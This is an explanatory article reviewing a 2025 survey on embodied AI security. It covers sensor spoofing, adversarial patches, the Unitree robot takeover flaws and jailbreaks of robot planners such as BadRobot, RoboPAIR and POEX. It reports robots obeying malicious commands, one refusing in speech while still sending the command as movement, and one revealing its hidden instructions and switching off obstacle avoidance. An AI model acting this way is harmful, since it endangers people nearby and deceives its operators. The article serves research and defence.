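# "Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI": the 2025 survey of vulnerabilities and attacks on robots

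## What does the survey cover, and how does it classify threats to robots?

Embodied AI means AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a body, such as a robot arm, a drone or a self-driving car. Robots in the 1980s and 1990s mostly followed fixed motions and hand-written rules. Engineers first used machine learning for single tasks, such as recognising objects or working out a robot's position, and later for more of the processing between camera and motor. In the 2020s they began to use language models, which learn from text and produce text, for planning, along with vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Users can now give a robot its task in ordinary words.

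Suppose someone asks a household robot to take a glass from the table to the kitchen. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the system that handles such a request into three layers. The perception layer combines camera images, distance measurements and readings from the robot's joints into a description of the scene, including the glass, the table edge and anyone nearby. The decision layer, often a language model, turns that description and the request into a plan: go to the table, grasp the glass, go to the kitchen, set it down. The plan is often in a fixed data format, so that ordinary software can match each step to one of the robot's skills. The control layer then works out a path for the arm and drives the motors along it, with frequent corrections. As the glass moves, the sensors register the changed scene and the cycle repeats. Vision-language-action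 models instead map the images and the instruction directly to movements, so there may be no written plan to inspect.

A robot can turn an error in its plan directly into movement and cause a collision that can't be undone, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no physical effect until a person acts on it. An attacker can cause such an error without access to the motors, by changing what the robot sees, hears or reads.

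*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* surveys the ways robots fail or come under attack. Wenpeng Xing, Minghao Li, Mohan Li and Meng Han posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 18 February 2025, and a second version a week later. They argue that earlier reviews dealt either with the weaknesses of AI in general or with isolated parts of a robot. The survey, which has 267 references, begins with vulnerabilities and then covers attacks, which take up by far the most space. The next chapter, on failure modes, names six that language and vision-language models share, including overconfidence when commands are vague and poor performance in surroundings unlike the training data. The survey ends with datasets and a conclusion, which refers back to defence strategies that have no chapter of their own.

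Nine of the survey's datasets concern robots, and they cover grasping, object handling and control. The datasets listed for testing safety consist of text, images and questions, so a model can pass all of them without moving anything. The survey does not point out this gap.

### Three classes of vulnerability

Xing and colleagues classify vulnerabilities by origin. Exogenous vulnerabilities come from outside the system, either from its surroundings or from an attacker. Endogenous vulnerabilities come from within it, such as hardware faults and software bugs. Inter-dimensional vulnerabilities arise when external and internal factors combine, for example when humid air wears out a component early.

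| Class | Subheading | Example in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | Dynamic environmental factors | A car's sensors misread road conditions |
| Exogenous | Physical attacks | Someone tampers with the hardware |
| Exogenous | Adversarial attacks | Tiny changes to an image mislead the perception model |
| Exogenous | Cybersecurity threats | The Mirai botnet took over devices with weak passwords |
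| Exogenous | Human interaction and safety protocol failures | A robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant |
| Endogenous | Sensor and input validation failures | A car misses an obstacle or misjudges a distance |
| Endogenous | Hardware and mechanical failures | A surgical robot malfunctions and the surgeon converts to open surgery |
| Endogenous | Software vulnerabilities and design flaws | A poor control algorithm drives unsafely in heavy traffic |
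| Inter-dimensional | Instruction misinterpretation | A self-driving car misreads a passenger's request |
| Inter-dimensional | Ethical and safety implications of interactive agents | A robot gives a wrong answer in a healthcare setting |
| Inter-dimensional | Lack of robustness in unseen environments | A navigating robot gets stuck in an unfamiliar building |

The survey lists accidents alongside attacks, which is convenient for someone responsible for a warehouse full of robots. That person has to worry about worn bearings as well as intruders, and can use the list as an inventory of both kinds of threat.

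### Attackers, targets and inputs

"Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI" also includes a threat model for attacks, which is a description of what an attacker knows, can access and wants. A white-box attacker has full access to the system's architecture, parameters and programming interfaces, which is realistic when the robot runs open-source software. A grey-box attacker has partial access, typically through a high-level interface, and works through sensor data or user commands. A black-box attacker doesn't know how the system works internally and can only send inputs and observe the results. Attackers target perception (cameras, laser scanners, GPS), control (the algorithms that govern movement) and communication (the wireless links that carry commands and updates).

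Xing and colleagues say the model will also cover attackers' goals, but they list targets instead. The omission matters because an attacker's goal affects how much control they need. Someone who wants to crash a delivery drone and someone who wants to steal its parcel may both attack the GPS receiver, but the thief needs far finer control. The model also omits physical distance, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat as a separate dimension in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* because an attack with a printed sign or a sound signal depends on conditions at the site.

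The survey's first table compares five ways of manipulating a robot's input:

| Attack | Domain | Target | Means | Result | Systems concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | Digital | Model predictions | Perturbed input | Misclassification | All machine learning |
| Sensor spoofing | Physical | Sensor data pipeline | Manipulated environment | Physical consequences | Embodied AI |
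| Command injection | Physical | Action execution | Malicious commands | Physical consequences | Systems operated by language |
| Prompt injection | Digital | Response generation | Malicious prompts | Harmful or unintended output | Language and vision-language models |
| Adversarial prompting | Digital | Response generation | Changes to a prompt's meaning | Harmful or unintended output | Language and vision-language models |

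The survey's distinction between digital and physical threats does not hold up well. It lists only output as the result of prompt injection, although according to the same chapter, control software turns a robot's model output into action. It classifies adversarial attacks as digital, yet its account of camera attacks includes stickers on objects and light projected onto surfaces. The table also does little to distinguish prompt injection from adversarial prompting, since their entries differ in only one column and it doesn't show who supplied the malicious text. In common usage, prompt injection means instructions planted in material that a model reads and then follows as if they came from its user.

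### Where the classes overlap

Under the survey's scheme, two engineers could easily file the same event under different headings, and they would then probably choose different repairs. For example, the survey lists accidents in which a car's sensors fail under exogenous vulnerability, as an effect of a changing environment, and again under endogenous vulnerability, as a fault in the sensors or in the checks on their data. It cites Wikipedia's list of Tesla Autopilot crashes both times, and a third time for the dangers of adversarial attacks.

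Cybersecurity also changes category within the survey. It is listed as an exogenous vulnerability. In the taxonomy of attacks, denial of service and message interception are still exogenous, but attacks on firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) and on the supply chain are endogenous, and ransomware is inter-dimensional. A few pages later, Xing and colleagues group interception, firmware, supply chain and ransomware attacks under the heading of cybersecurity threats.

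The survey's attack taxonomy describes attacks as "centric" to a vulnerability, so its labels may refer to the weakness exploited rather than the attacker's position. That reading explains why corrupted firmware is endogenous, since the weakness is inside the robot, but not why message interception is exogenous. The survey attributes interception to weak encryption, which is also a weakness inside the robot. The inter-dimensional class is a bigger problem because its leading example is a cyber attack that exploits a software flaw. Most cyber attacks exploit some flaw in software or its configuration, so this class could include nearly all of them.

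Some attacks fit more than one of the survey's three classes. If an attacker leaves a printed instruction to go elsewhere on the household robot's route to the kitchen, the robot may read it correctly and obey. An engineer could call this threat exogenous because the attacker put the paper in the robot's environment, endogenous because the software failed to validate its input, or inter-dimensional because it involves instruction misinterpretation. The table of input attacks does not settle the matter. The manipulated environment suggests sensor spoofing, although no sensor reading was false. The malicious command suggests command injection, and because it works through a language model, it also suggests prompt injection. The robot lacks a rule about whose words count as orders. Better cameras would not fix that, and an engineer could not identify the missing rule from any of the three classes.

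### The incidents behind the classes

The survey's real-world cases are also weaker support than they appear. Xing and colleagues attribute the 2015 Volkswagen death to a malfunctioning collaborative robot, a type built to work in direct contact with people, and to failed safety protocols. But Volkswagen said at the time that the robot was not one of its lightweight models that work alongside people and had no technical defect (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Worker killed by robot at VW plant*). The company kept robots of this kind in safety cages, and the technician was inside the cage installing the robot. A company spokesman said initial findings pointed to human error, while prosecutors considered charges (Fox Business, *Robot grabs worker, causing fatal injuries at Volkswagen plant in Germany*).

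Volkswagen had an interest in that account, which came within days. Writing for the US institute for occupational safety that November, Murashov, Hearl and Howard (2015) still found it unclear in *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker* whether engineering or human error was to blame. They too call the machine an industrial robot. The distinction between industrial and collaborative robots affects what lesson people draw from the accident. The main protection around an industrial robot is distance, which is lost when a person has to step inside the guarded area, so Murashov and colleagues ask for redundant safety measures during maintenance. Someone who believes the victim was working beside a collaborative robot would look for the fault in proximity sensors and software.

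The survey says that someone hijacked a civilian drone in 2012 by GPS spoofing, which means feeding its receiver counterfeit satellite signals, and that this led to illegal use. The hijackers were University of Texas researchers. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a test they carried out on 19 June 2012 at the White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The university owned the drone, a five-foot helicopter in its standard configuration, and a safety pilot stood by. From a hilltop about 620 metres away, the team took over the GPS receiver while the drone hovered at about 60 feet, and in the final three demonstrations they forced it sharply downward. The BBC's report, excerpted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Researchers Use Spoofing to ‘Hack’ Into a Flying Drone* (2012), also presents the episode as a $1,000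 dare from the department.

Shepard and colleagues themselves use the word "hijack", and their demonstration proves the technical point the survey cites it for. It is also relevant to the goals missing from the threat model. The team controlled the drone in three dimensions, but only for short periods. They judged it easy to make a drone crash but hard to steer it precisely, because steering requires the attacker to know its true position to within metres at every moment.

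The malicious incidents that the survey names (Mirai, the SolarWinds compromise and the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline) struck computer networks and connected devices. The incidents it names involving robots, drones or cars were accidents, malfunctions or an authorised test. The survey therefore relies on analogy and laboratory work for its argument about criminal attacks on robots. That is reasonable for a technology still coming into use, but it doesn't show how often such attacks occur.

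### The 2026 version and two rivals

In the version published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2026, Xing and Li replace the three origins with foundational, integration and contextual risks. According to the abstract, foundational vulnerabilities stem from the limits of present AI architectures and training, integration vulnerabilities from the way cyber-physical components fit together, and contextual vulnerabilities from changing surroundings and deployment conditions. Manipulated prompts and images belong to the foundational class. Message interception belongs to the integration class, as do firmware, side-channel and supply-chain attacks, while sensor spoofing falls mostly in the contextual class.

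The new scheme groups the scattered cyber attacks together again. Its classes also correspond roughly to the people who can act on a problem: the developer who trains the model, the engineer who assembles the robot and the operator who decides where it works. This makes it more useful than the old scheme for assigning responsibility. The printed instruction is still hard to assign. It enters through the place of deployment and succeeds because of how the model handles text, so the operator and the developer could each regard it as the other's concern.

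Liu and colleagues, at Wuhan University, classify attacks on robots by point of entry. In their model, a robot uses the user's task, stored context and sensor readings to record the state of the world, then reasons, plans, issues an action command and changes its environment. They treat each handover between these stages as a trust boundary, because information gains influence over the robot's body as it passes. An attack belongs to the first boundary that the attacker directly compromises, whatever happens afterwards. They write an attack as ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩, where B₀ is that first boundary, M is the mechanism, P is the path along which the damage spreads, and E is the final effect.

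"Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI" distinguishes twelve entry points for threats, grouped in five layers. One covers everything before deployment, including training data and third-party components. Five concern incoming information: user instructions, context and memory, the meaning of things in the scene, raw sensor signals, and the recorded state of the world. Three concern the model's output: its reasoning, its plans, and its action commands. The last three are networks and middleware, messages from other robots, and the direct control of movement.

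The attack using the sheet of paper now has one place in the classification. The sensor signal is accurate, so the attack enters through the meaning of things in the scene, and the fault lies in the authority that the robot's software gives to what it reads there. If the attacker had altered the image with a disruptive pattern or a beam of light, the entry point would have been the sensor signal. The mechanism is prompt injection whether the words are on the paper, typed by the user, retrieved from a stored document or sent by another robot, but each of these is a different entry point. Defenders can use the classification to choose a remedy. For text in the scene, they need to check where it came from and what it is allowed to change, while a distorted image calls for more robust perception.

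Liu and colleagues also use this scheme to show where research is thin. Of the 58 attack records they collected up to 15 August 2026, 29 involve sensor signals and 29 involve action commands, with some records counted under more than one entry point. Only four concern the recorded state of the world, and two concern context and memory. They warn that these figures measure researchers' attention, not the likelihood of an attack. They also concede that sorting the attacks takes judgement, especially for models that turn images directly into movement without a separate plan. Because the scheme begins with an attacker, the Volkswagen death doesn't fit any of its twelve entry points, whereas the 2025 survey at least had a heading for it.

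Ma and colleagues, at Shandong University, doubt that there is always a single point of failure. In the glass example, the robot can fail even without an attacker. A plan to grasp the glass quickly matches the user's request, but the glass may slip if the acceleration exceeds what friction allows, which depends on the grip, the angle and the surface. In the notation of control theory, the next state is s′ = f(s, a), so the same action a can be safe from one state s and harmful from another that looks almost identical. The perception layer may also place the glass slightly off because a bowl partly hides it. The planner usually receives that position without any measure of its uncertainty, so the robot moves its arm when it should slow down or look again. Its next observation then starts from the result of that error.

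They mainly argue that a robot's movement can be dangerous even when each layer chooses correctly by its own criteria, because every handover between layers discards information. The language model selects the best goal for the request, the planner selects the best path to that goal, and the controller selects the best motor inputs for that path. But if the path curves around a person, the controller receives the curve without the reason for it, and so cannot distinguish a harmless deviation from a dangerous one. Such a failure doesn't clearly fit the exogenous or endogenous class, since it requires neither an outside cause nor a broken part. The inter-dimensional class is the closest fit.

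The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from benchmarks and studies of particular mechanisms. Ma and colleagues do not count real failures by cause, so the share that arises this way is unknown. Their table of attacks also simplifies their argument. It links each of three kinds of attack to exactly one violated assumption, although a printed command would violate at least two, the integrity of the user's intent and the stability of the environment. The practical advice still holds despite these objections. A controller can respect every physical limit while carrying out an unsafe goal, so a defender who has tested each layer separately still has to test the assembled robot on the whole task.

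## How can an attacker deceive a robot's sensors or take over its software?

Sensors turn light, sound, motion and radio waves into numbers, which a robot's software mostly uses without checking them. An attacker who can produce the right light, sound or radio wave can change those numbers without touching the robot. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed 71 papers on such attacks against self-driving cars, drones and warehouse vehicles. The 2025 survey follows their review closely and reuses its illustration of the main techniques.

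### False signals, sensor by sensor

LiDAR, which scans the surroundings with laser pulses, works out distance from the time an echo takes to return. So do ultrasonic sensors and radar. The formula is

d = v × t / 2

where v is the speed of the signal and t is the time between sending and receiving. The division by two accounts for the journey out and back. Light covers about 300 million metres a second, so if an attacker gets the LiDAR to accept an echo that is 100 nanoseconds late, the object appears 300,000,000 × 0.0000001 / 2 = 15 metres too far away. A wall 20 metres ahead moves to 35.

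Sound travels at 340 metres a second, so causing the same error in an ultrasonic sensor would take a delay of 88 milliseconds, nearly 900,000 times as long as for LiDAR. That makes ultrasonic sensors much cheaper to fool. Xu and colleagues put the cost of the equipment at under $100, against more than $1,000 for LiDAR, although the ultrasonic attack works only from within about two metres. An attacker can also make either sensor detect an obstacle that isn't there, and a car that brakes hard for it on a motorway may be hit from behind.

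Newer LiDAR units vary the timing of their pulses and mark them with a recognisable pattern, which stops attackers from inserting false points of their choice, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*. The researchers it reports on still hid five real cars from newer units.

An attacker can deceive a GPS receiver because satellite signals are faint by the time they reach the ground and an ordinary receiver cannot check who sent them. The receiver locks on to a stronger counterfeit signal, and the attacker then shifts the position it calculates, as the University of Texas team did at White Sands. A false position can also cause errors in other functions. Xu and colleagues describe an attack on a car that used its position to decide where in the camera image to look for traffic lights. The false position made it look in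 the wrong place, and it ran a red light.

Motion sensors contain a tiny mass on a spring. Sound at the spring's resonant frequency makes the mass vibrate, and the sensor reports a rotation or acceleration that isn't happening. A drone may then try to correct a tilt it doesn't have and crash. Researchers have done this from more than 37 metres away, but the sound is loud enough for bystanders to notice. If a camera uses the same kind of sensor to steady its picture, it compensates for the false movement and blurs the image.

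Microphones can pick up commands that people cannot hear. The attacker sends the command as ultrasound. The microphone's amplifier does not respond in exact proportion to its input, so it produces new tones at the differences between the ultrasonic frequencies, and these tones can fall within the range of speech. The attack thus turns inaudible sound into ordinary speech inside the device, although Xing and colleagues mistakenly write that it converts ultrasound "into inaudible ranges".

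The survey covers touch sensors in much less detail. It mentions tampering, false force readings and interference between neighbouring elements, but doesn't explain how an attacker would produce any of these or how large the effect would be. Xu and colleagues don't provide these details either, because they wrote about vehicles, which can manage without a sense of touch, and left out pressure sensors. The missing detail matters most for robots with hands, such as the household robot from the previous section, which needs touch to judge how hard to hold the glass.

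The survey has no entry for thermal cameras. University of Florida researchers have since found three weaknesses in how these cameras process images and showed that an attacker can create phantom obstacles without physical access, according to heise online's *Study*. Cars and drones use thermal cameras at night and in fog, when ordinary cameras are least useful for checking what the thermal cameras detect.

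### True measurements that a model misreads

An attacker can corrupt a camera's picture by shining a laser into the lens. An attacker can also put a printed patch on a stop sign, which the camera records accurately but a model then misinterprets. The patch is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a model misinterpret it. Xing and colleagues discuss both as attacks on vision sensors, but the two need different defenses. A second camera may reveal the laser attack, since its picture will differ. However, it will record the same patch, and if the same model processes both pictures, it will probably make the same mistake twice.

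The usual explanation for adversarial examples starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose four inputs have weights 2, −1, 3 and −2, and the model classifies a picture as a stop sign whenever the total is above zero. The total for one picture is 0.5. The attacker changes every input by 0.1, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative ones. The total changes by −0.2 − 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.8 and falls to −0.3, so the model no longer classifies the picture as a stop sign, even though each input changed by only 0.1.

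In general, if each input changes by ε in the direction set by its weight, the total shifts by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

which grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. If every weight has size 0.1 and every input changes by 0.01, the total shifts by about 150. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.4, which is why a model can cope with a noisy picture and still fail on a carefully altered one that looks cleaner.

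Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples mainly because they behave nearly linearly over much of their range, even though they are not linear. Xing and colleagues give the same explanation in section 3.1.2, citing "near-linear behavior in high-dimensional input spaces". But in section 3.3 they attribute the vulnerability largely to the "inherent non-linearity of neural networks" and cite the 2014 paper, which had rejected that explanation.

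The mistake in section 3.3 could mislead an engineer into thinking that a simpler, more linear model would be safer. According to the linear account, such a model would be just as easy to fool. That account is probably incomplete, and Xing and colleagues also point to gaps in training data and to models' sensitivity to fine image detail that people overlook, but neither factor makes the sentence in section 3.3 correct.

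### How well the attacks work outside the laboratory

Xu and colleagues identified 103 ways false sensor data could make a vehicle take a wrong action. Earlier researchers had demonstrated 26 of them. Xu and colleagues derived the other 77 from a model of how a vehicle's functions feed into one another, and judged that most would be easy to carry out with known techniques.

In *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*, Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 12 well-known attacks on drones and other robotic vehicles (six types, each at two strengths) and at first failed with six of them. For example, their GPS spoofing failed because the drone's receiver also used satellites from other systems and its motion sensors contradicted the false position. The attack worked only after they fitted a receiver limited to GPS and made the software rely on it more heavily.

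They then built a tool that varied the conditions in simulation and raised the number of successful attacks to 11. On average, an attack needed 4.4 kinds of precondition, many of which the original papers had not reported. Software made a large difference. Under the same magnetic interference, a drone running an old version of the ArduPilot autopilot crashed, while one running a recent version showed no ill effects.

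Kim and colleagues checked 30,059 logs from users of two popular autopilots to find out how common the right conditions are. On average, 57.08% of the configurations were open to attack, which is high enough to undermine the view of the developers they contacted, who thought such attacks were impractical. But this is not a success rate, because nobody attacked those machines. Half of the 12 attacks also assume abilities that no one has demonstrated in the real world, such as disturbing all of a drone's motion sensors at once.

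The best evidence on adversarial patches against cars comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). Attackers rarely have access to a manufacturer's model, so they have to design the patch on a public model and hope it also works on the manufacturer's. Wang and colleagues reproduced three published methods for hiding stop signs and speed limit signs, using two public models to design the patches. They then drove four production cars from model years 2023 and 2024 past the patched signs, three times for each combination.

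Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both against stop sign recognition in the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer.

Part of the reason may be that three of the four cars remembered signs. A car that had seen a sign for one second still remembered it a minute after the researchers hid it, and cleared it only when it drove past the spot. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed at every moment of the approach, while an attack that invents a sign has to succeed only once. If p is the chance of success at each of n independent moments, the overall chance is pⁿ for hiding and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for inventing. Over ten moments, a patch that hides the sign 90% of the time succeeds on 35% of approaches, while a fake sign that fools the car 10% of the time succeeds on 65%.

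Real moments are not independent, but this memory still has a large effect on published results. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of earlier attacks to allow for it, some fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even where the attacker knew the model completely.

Memory can't fully explain why the cars resisted the attacks, because the car without it resisted every attack and the one car that failed had it. The tests also took place on a rooftop car park in bright sunshine at 5 miles an hour, which gave each camera more chances to detect the sign than it would have in a faster car. The team tried only attacks that hide signs on the cars, so the low success rate is little evidence of how well the cars would resist fake signs, which the same memory would make more effective.

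LiDAR spoofing has done better against a moving car. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), researchers launched attacks from 110 metres away against a car travelling at 60 km/h. They removed an object from its LiDAR data with at least 96% success until the car was within its braking distance of 20 metres. The car ran a popular self-driving software package, so the result doesn't show how a manufacturer's production system would respond. Spoofing may have done better than the patches because an attacker who removes the measurement has less need to guess how an unknown model will interpret it.

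### Robots controlled by vision-language-action models

Xu and colleagues left out robots that run on a single model, because in 2022 these were mostly academic. In *Phantom Menace* (2025), Lu, Chen and colleagues tested four vision-language-action models against six attacks on cameras and two on microphones. The camera attacks used lasers, projected images, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound. The attackers knew nothing about the models. After many simulations, the team carried out the attacks on a real robot arm trained to pick up a block and put it down. The table shows how often the arm still completed its task.

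| Model | No attack | Six camera attacks together | Microphone drowned out | False command added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 5 of 10 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8 of 10 | 1 of 60 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| π0 | 10 of 10 | 11 of 60 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| π0-fast | 10 of 10 | 0 of 60 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Under attack, the arm dropped objects, hit its surroundings, grasped the wrong thing or moved erratically. The false command stopped OpenVLA-OFT completely but barely affected the two π0 models. Lu and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA-OFT was more vulnerable because its designers had strengthened its ability to follow instructions. If so, making a robot better at following its owner's instructions also makes it more likely to obey an intruder's commands played through a loudspeaker.

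They also say that the real tests strongly agree with the simulations, but their figures for the π0 models contradict this. In the simulator, π0-fast still succeeded 41% to 96% of the time under the strongest ultrasound blur, depending on the set of tasks. On the real arm, it failed all ten trials. The real trials involved only one task, and the models had only an hour of recorded movements from that arm to learn from, which may have made them fragile. Even so, a manufacturer relying on the simulator would have badly overestimated this model's resistance.

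Adversarial patches can be just as damaging in simulation. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), one patch cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 0% and 7% on four sets of tasks, though the researchers had optimised it on only one of them. π0's rate fell to between 8% and 40%. Adding a second robot arm to the scene reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 7% or less and π0's to between 25% and 61%.

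A patch that works on new tasks may still fail on a new model. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues say that most existing patches fit one model too closely to work on unknown ones, and they designed theirs to overcome this limit. Wang and colleagues had run into the same problem with production cars.

### Attacks through networks and software

An attacker who gets into the robot's software does not need to deceive its sensors. Xing and colleagues describe several such attacks. Someone can intercept the messages between a robot and its control station or cloud service, then read or alter them. Malicious firmware can survive a restart, and it is hard to detect because it runs beneath the programs that look for intruders. An attacker can also work out an encryption key from side channels such as power consumption, timing or electromagnetic emissions. This does not control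 the robot directly, but the stolen key can make it possible to intercept messages. Ransomware locks the control software until the owner pays, and a supply chain attack plants a malicious part or code before the robot reaches its owner.

Most of the survey's robot examples in this chapter are hypothetical, but a real one emerged seven months after its publication. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw affected two four-legged models and two humanoids, and gave an attacker within radio range complete control.

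An attacker could copy the robot's data or block later repairs, and an infected robot could infect others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, rates the vulnerability's severity as high, at 7.3 out of 10, in its database entry *CVE-2025-35027*.

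Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May and say the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme disclosed new flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid that again allowed a complete takeover. An intruder could spy through the robot's cameras and microphones or switch off its collision detection, a serious risk in a machine weighing about 40 kilograms. Laflamme also showed that one robot could attack another, but Paganini (2026) points out in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the test involved only two robots in the same room. No one knows how far an infection would spread through a warehouse.

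Unitree cooperated this time and paid Laflamme $5,000. By early August it had fixed its cloud service, which had given any registered user the means to access other people's robots. The flaws in the robot itself are harder to fix, and no firmware version had been confirmed to fix them when the disclosure came out, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

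Neither disclosure involved a known criminal attack, but both show how software flaws can expose more robots than sensor attacks do. An attacker using a laser or an adversarial patch has to get the conditions right at each site, whereas a firmware flaw is present in every robot that runs the affected version. Unitree could fix its cloud service for all customers at once, but a firmware fix protects only the robots that receive it.

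## Can a jailbreak make a robot act dangerously?

An attacker can also attack a robot through its instructions, without falsifying a sensor signal or breaking into its software. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. Most research on jailbreaks concerns chatbots, and Xing and colleagues draw heavily on that research to describe four main families of attacks on language and vision-language models.

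Some attacks steer the model's choice of words as it writes. A language model scores every possible next word, so an attacker who can change the scores can push the model towards a harmful answer. The survey gives three examples, but one is a watermark that helps people recognise machine-written text, not an attack.

A second family of attacks works by retraining the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can badly weaken a model's safety with only a few harmful examples, and even mostly harmless data can weaken it somewhat. A robot maker that adapts a general model to its own machines could therefore make the model less safe by accident.

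Crafted prompts are the largest family of jailbreaks. An attacker can translate a request into a language that was rare in the model's training data, put it in code or present it as fiction. In a method called PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request until it works. Another method, GCG, calculates which text substitutions make the model more likely to comply, then adds the resulting string of odd-looking text to the request. The fourth family uses images or sound, for example by placing the harmful request inside a picture.

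The survey classes the first two families as white-box and crafted prompts as black-box. Someone talking to a household robot can use crafted prompts without access to the model's scores or training. But GCG doesn't fit the black-box label, because its calculation needs the model's internals. An attacker without that access has to run GCG on an open model and hope the resulting text also works on the robot's model.

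### From agreement to movement

Chatbot jailbreaks "may not be fully applicable" to robots, according to section 3.1.4 of the survey. A chatbot jailbreak succeeds once the model writes something harmful, but a robot jailbreak must also get the model to produce a plan that the control software can run.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of an attacker's attempts win the model's agreement. If 60% of those give a coherent plan, and the robot can run 70% of the coherent plans, the share that ends in action is

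0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.336

or about 34%. An experimenter who counted agreement would report 80% for the same attack. A perfect jailbreak would raise the final share only to 42%, whereas making every agreed plan coherent would raise it to 56%.

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) found that PAIR's prompts often failed because they asked for information instead of action, or led the model to call functions the robot didn't have.

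The plan's format can also help the attacker. Many robots' models answer in JSON, a data format with labelled fields, and use one field for speech and another for movement. *BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows a model that politely refuses in the speech field but still sends the forbidden command to the control software in the movement field.

Xing and colleagues offer no experiment to support their remark, although three had appeared by the end of 2024: BadRobot, RoboPAIR (the attack in Robey and colleagues' paper) and POEX. The survey cites none of these, but it describes PAIR and GCG, the chatbot methods that RoboPAIR and POEX build on. The survey's section 3.1.4 also closely resembles a passage in BadRobot, including the call for a "new attack paradigm" and the use of the data formats JSON and YAML as examples.

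### What the three experiments found

| Attack | System | Attacker's access | What counted as success | Plain request | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRobot | Two real robot arms | Voice only | The arm carried out the malicious command | 22.85% | 68.57% |
| RoboPAIR | Dolphins, a driving model | Full | A written plan for dangerous driving | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| RoboPAIR | Jackal, a wheeled robot | Partial | The robot took actions towards the harmful task | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
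| RoboPAIR | Go2, a robot dog | Queries only | The requested movement took place | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| POEX | Three open models | Full | A harmful plan judged executable | 26% | 60% |

The last column includes both movements and plans, so its figures can't be used to rank the attacks. Dolphins, for example, generated descriptions of what a car should do from short video clips, without moving a car.

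Zhang and colleagues first tried 100 existing chatbot jailbreaks on a robot planner run by GPT-4 Turbo. Direct malicious requests produced harmful actions 25% of the time, while the five types of jailbreak did so 1% to 14% of the time. The jailbreaks were less effective because they told the model to play a character, and it then stopped responding as a robot's controller. The team's own three methods, which kept the model in its role as a robot, produced harmful actions 83%, 66% and 65% of the time. Against the newer GPT-4o, they did so 45% to 54% of the time.

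The tests on real robot arms covered seven categories of request, including fraud, pornography and hateful conduct as well as physical harm, so the 68.57% figure is not a rate of physical injury or damage. Zhang and colleagues also tested published robot-planning systems in simulators, and their attacks again worked much better than plain requests.

RoboPAIR adds an executability check to PAIR. One language model writes a prompt, the robot's model answers, and a judge scores how harmful the answer is. A fourth model checks whether the robot has the functions that the answer calls. The scores go back to the first model, which tries again for up to ten rounds. On the Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded 35 times out of 35, compared with 5 out of 35 for PAIR.

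Robey and colleagues could reach the Go2, a commercial robot, only through its voice assistant. However, they got it to reveal its hidden instructions and used them to develop the attack offline, so they knew more than a black-box attacker normally would. They also got it to switch off its obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into whatever was in its path.

The researchers hardly needed the automated attack. After a robot refused the full request, they asked for the same result with the harmful details left out, and this worked in 101 of 105 trials across the three systems. In one task, the Go2 "delivered a bomb" by walking forward a metre and sitting down. There was no bomb, and the movement was harmless. A model that judges only the wording cannot tell such an order from an innocent one, because the danger depends on what the robot is carrying and who is nearby. Robey and colleagues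 conclude that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned", even when nobody is trying to trick them.

In *POEX*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how often models accept harmful instructions and how often they turn them into plans a robot can execute. They gave 150 harmful instructions to 20 models, each acting as the planner for a simulated arm. With the usual robot prompt and no jailbreak, the models accepted 88% of the instructions on average and produced an executable harmful plan for 76%, so acceptance usually led to an executable plan.

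The loss was much larger under GCG. Lu and colleagues added safety rules to the prompt and attacked three open models. By GCG's own scoring, the attack succeeded 77% of the time on average, but only 42% of attempts produced an executable harmful plan. The odd text that got the models to agree apparently also damaged their planning. This supports the survey's remark, but it suggests that much of the problem lies in the chatbot attack itself, since the same kind of robot planner turned most plain harmful requests into usable plans.

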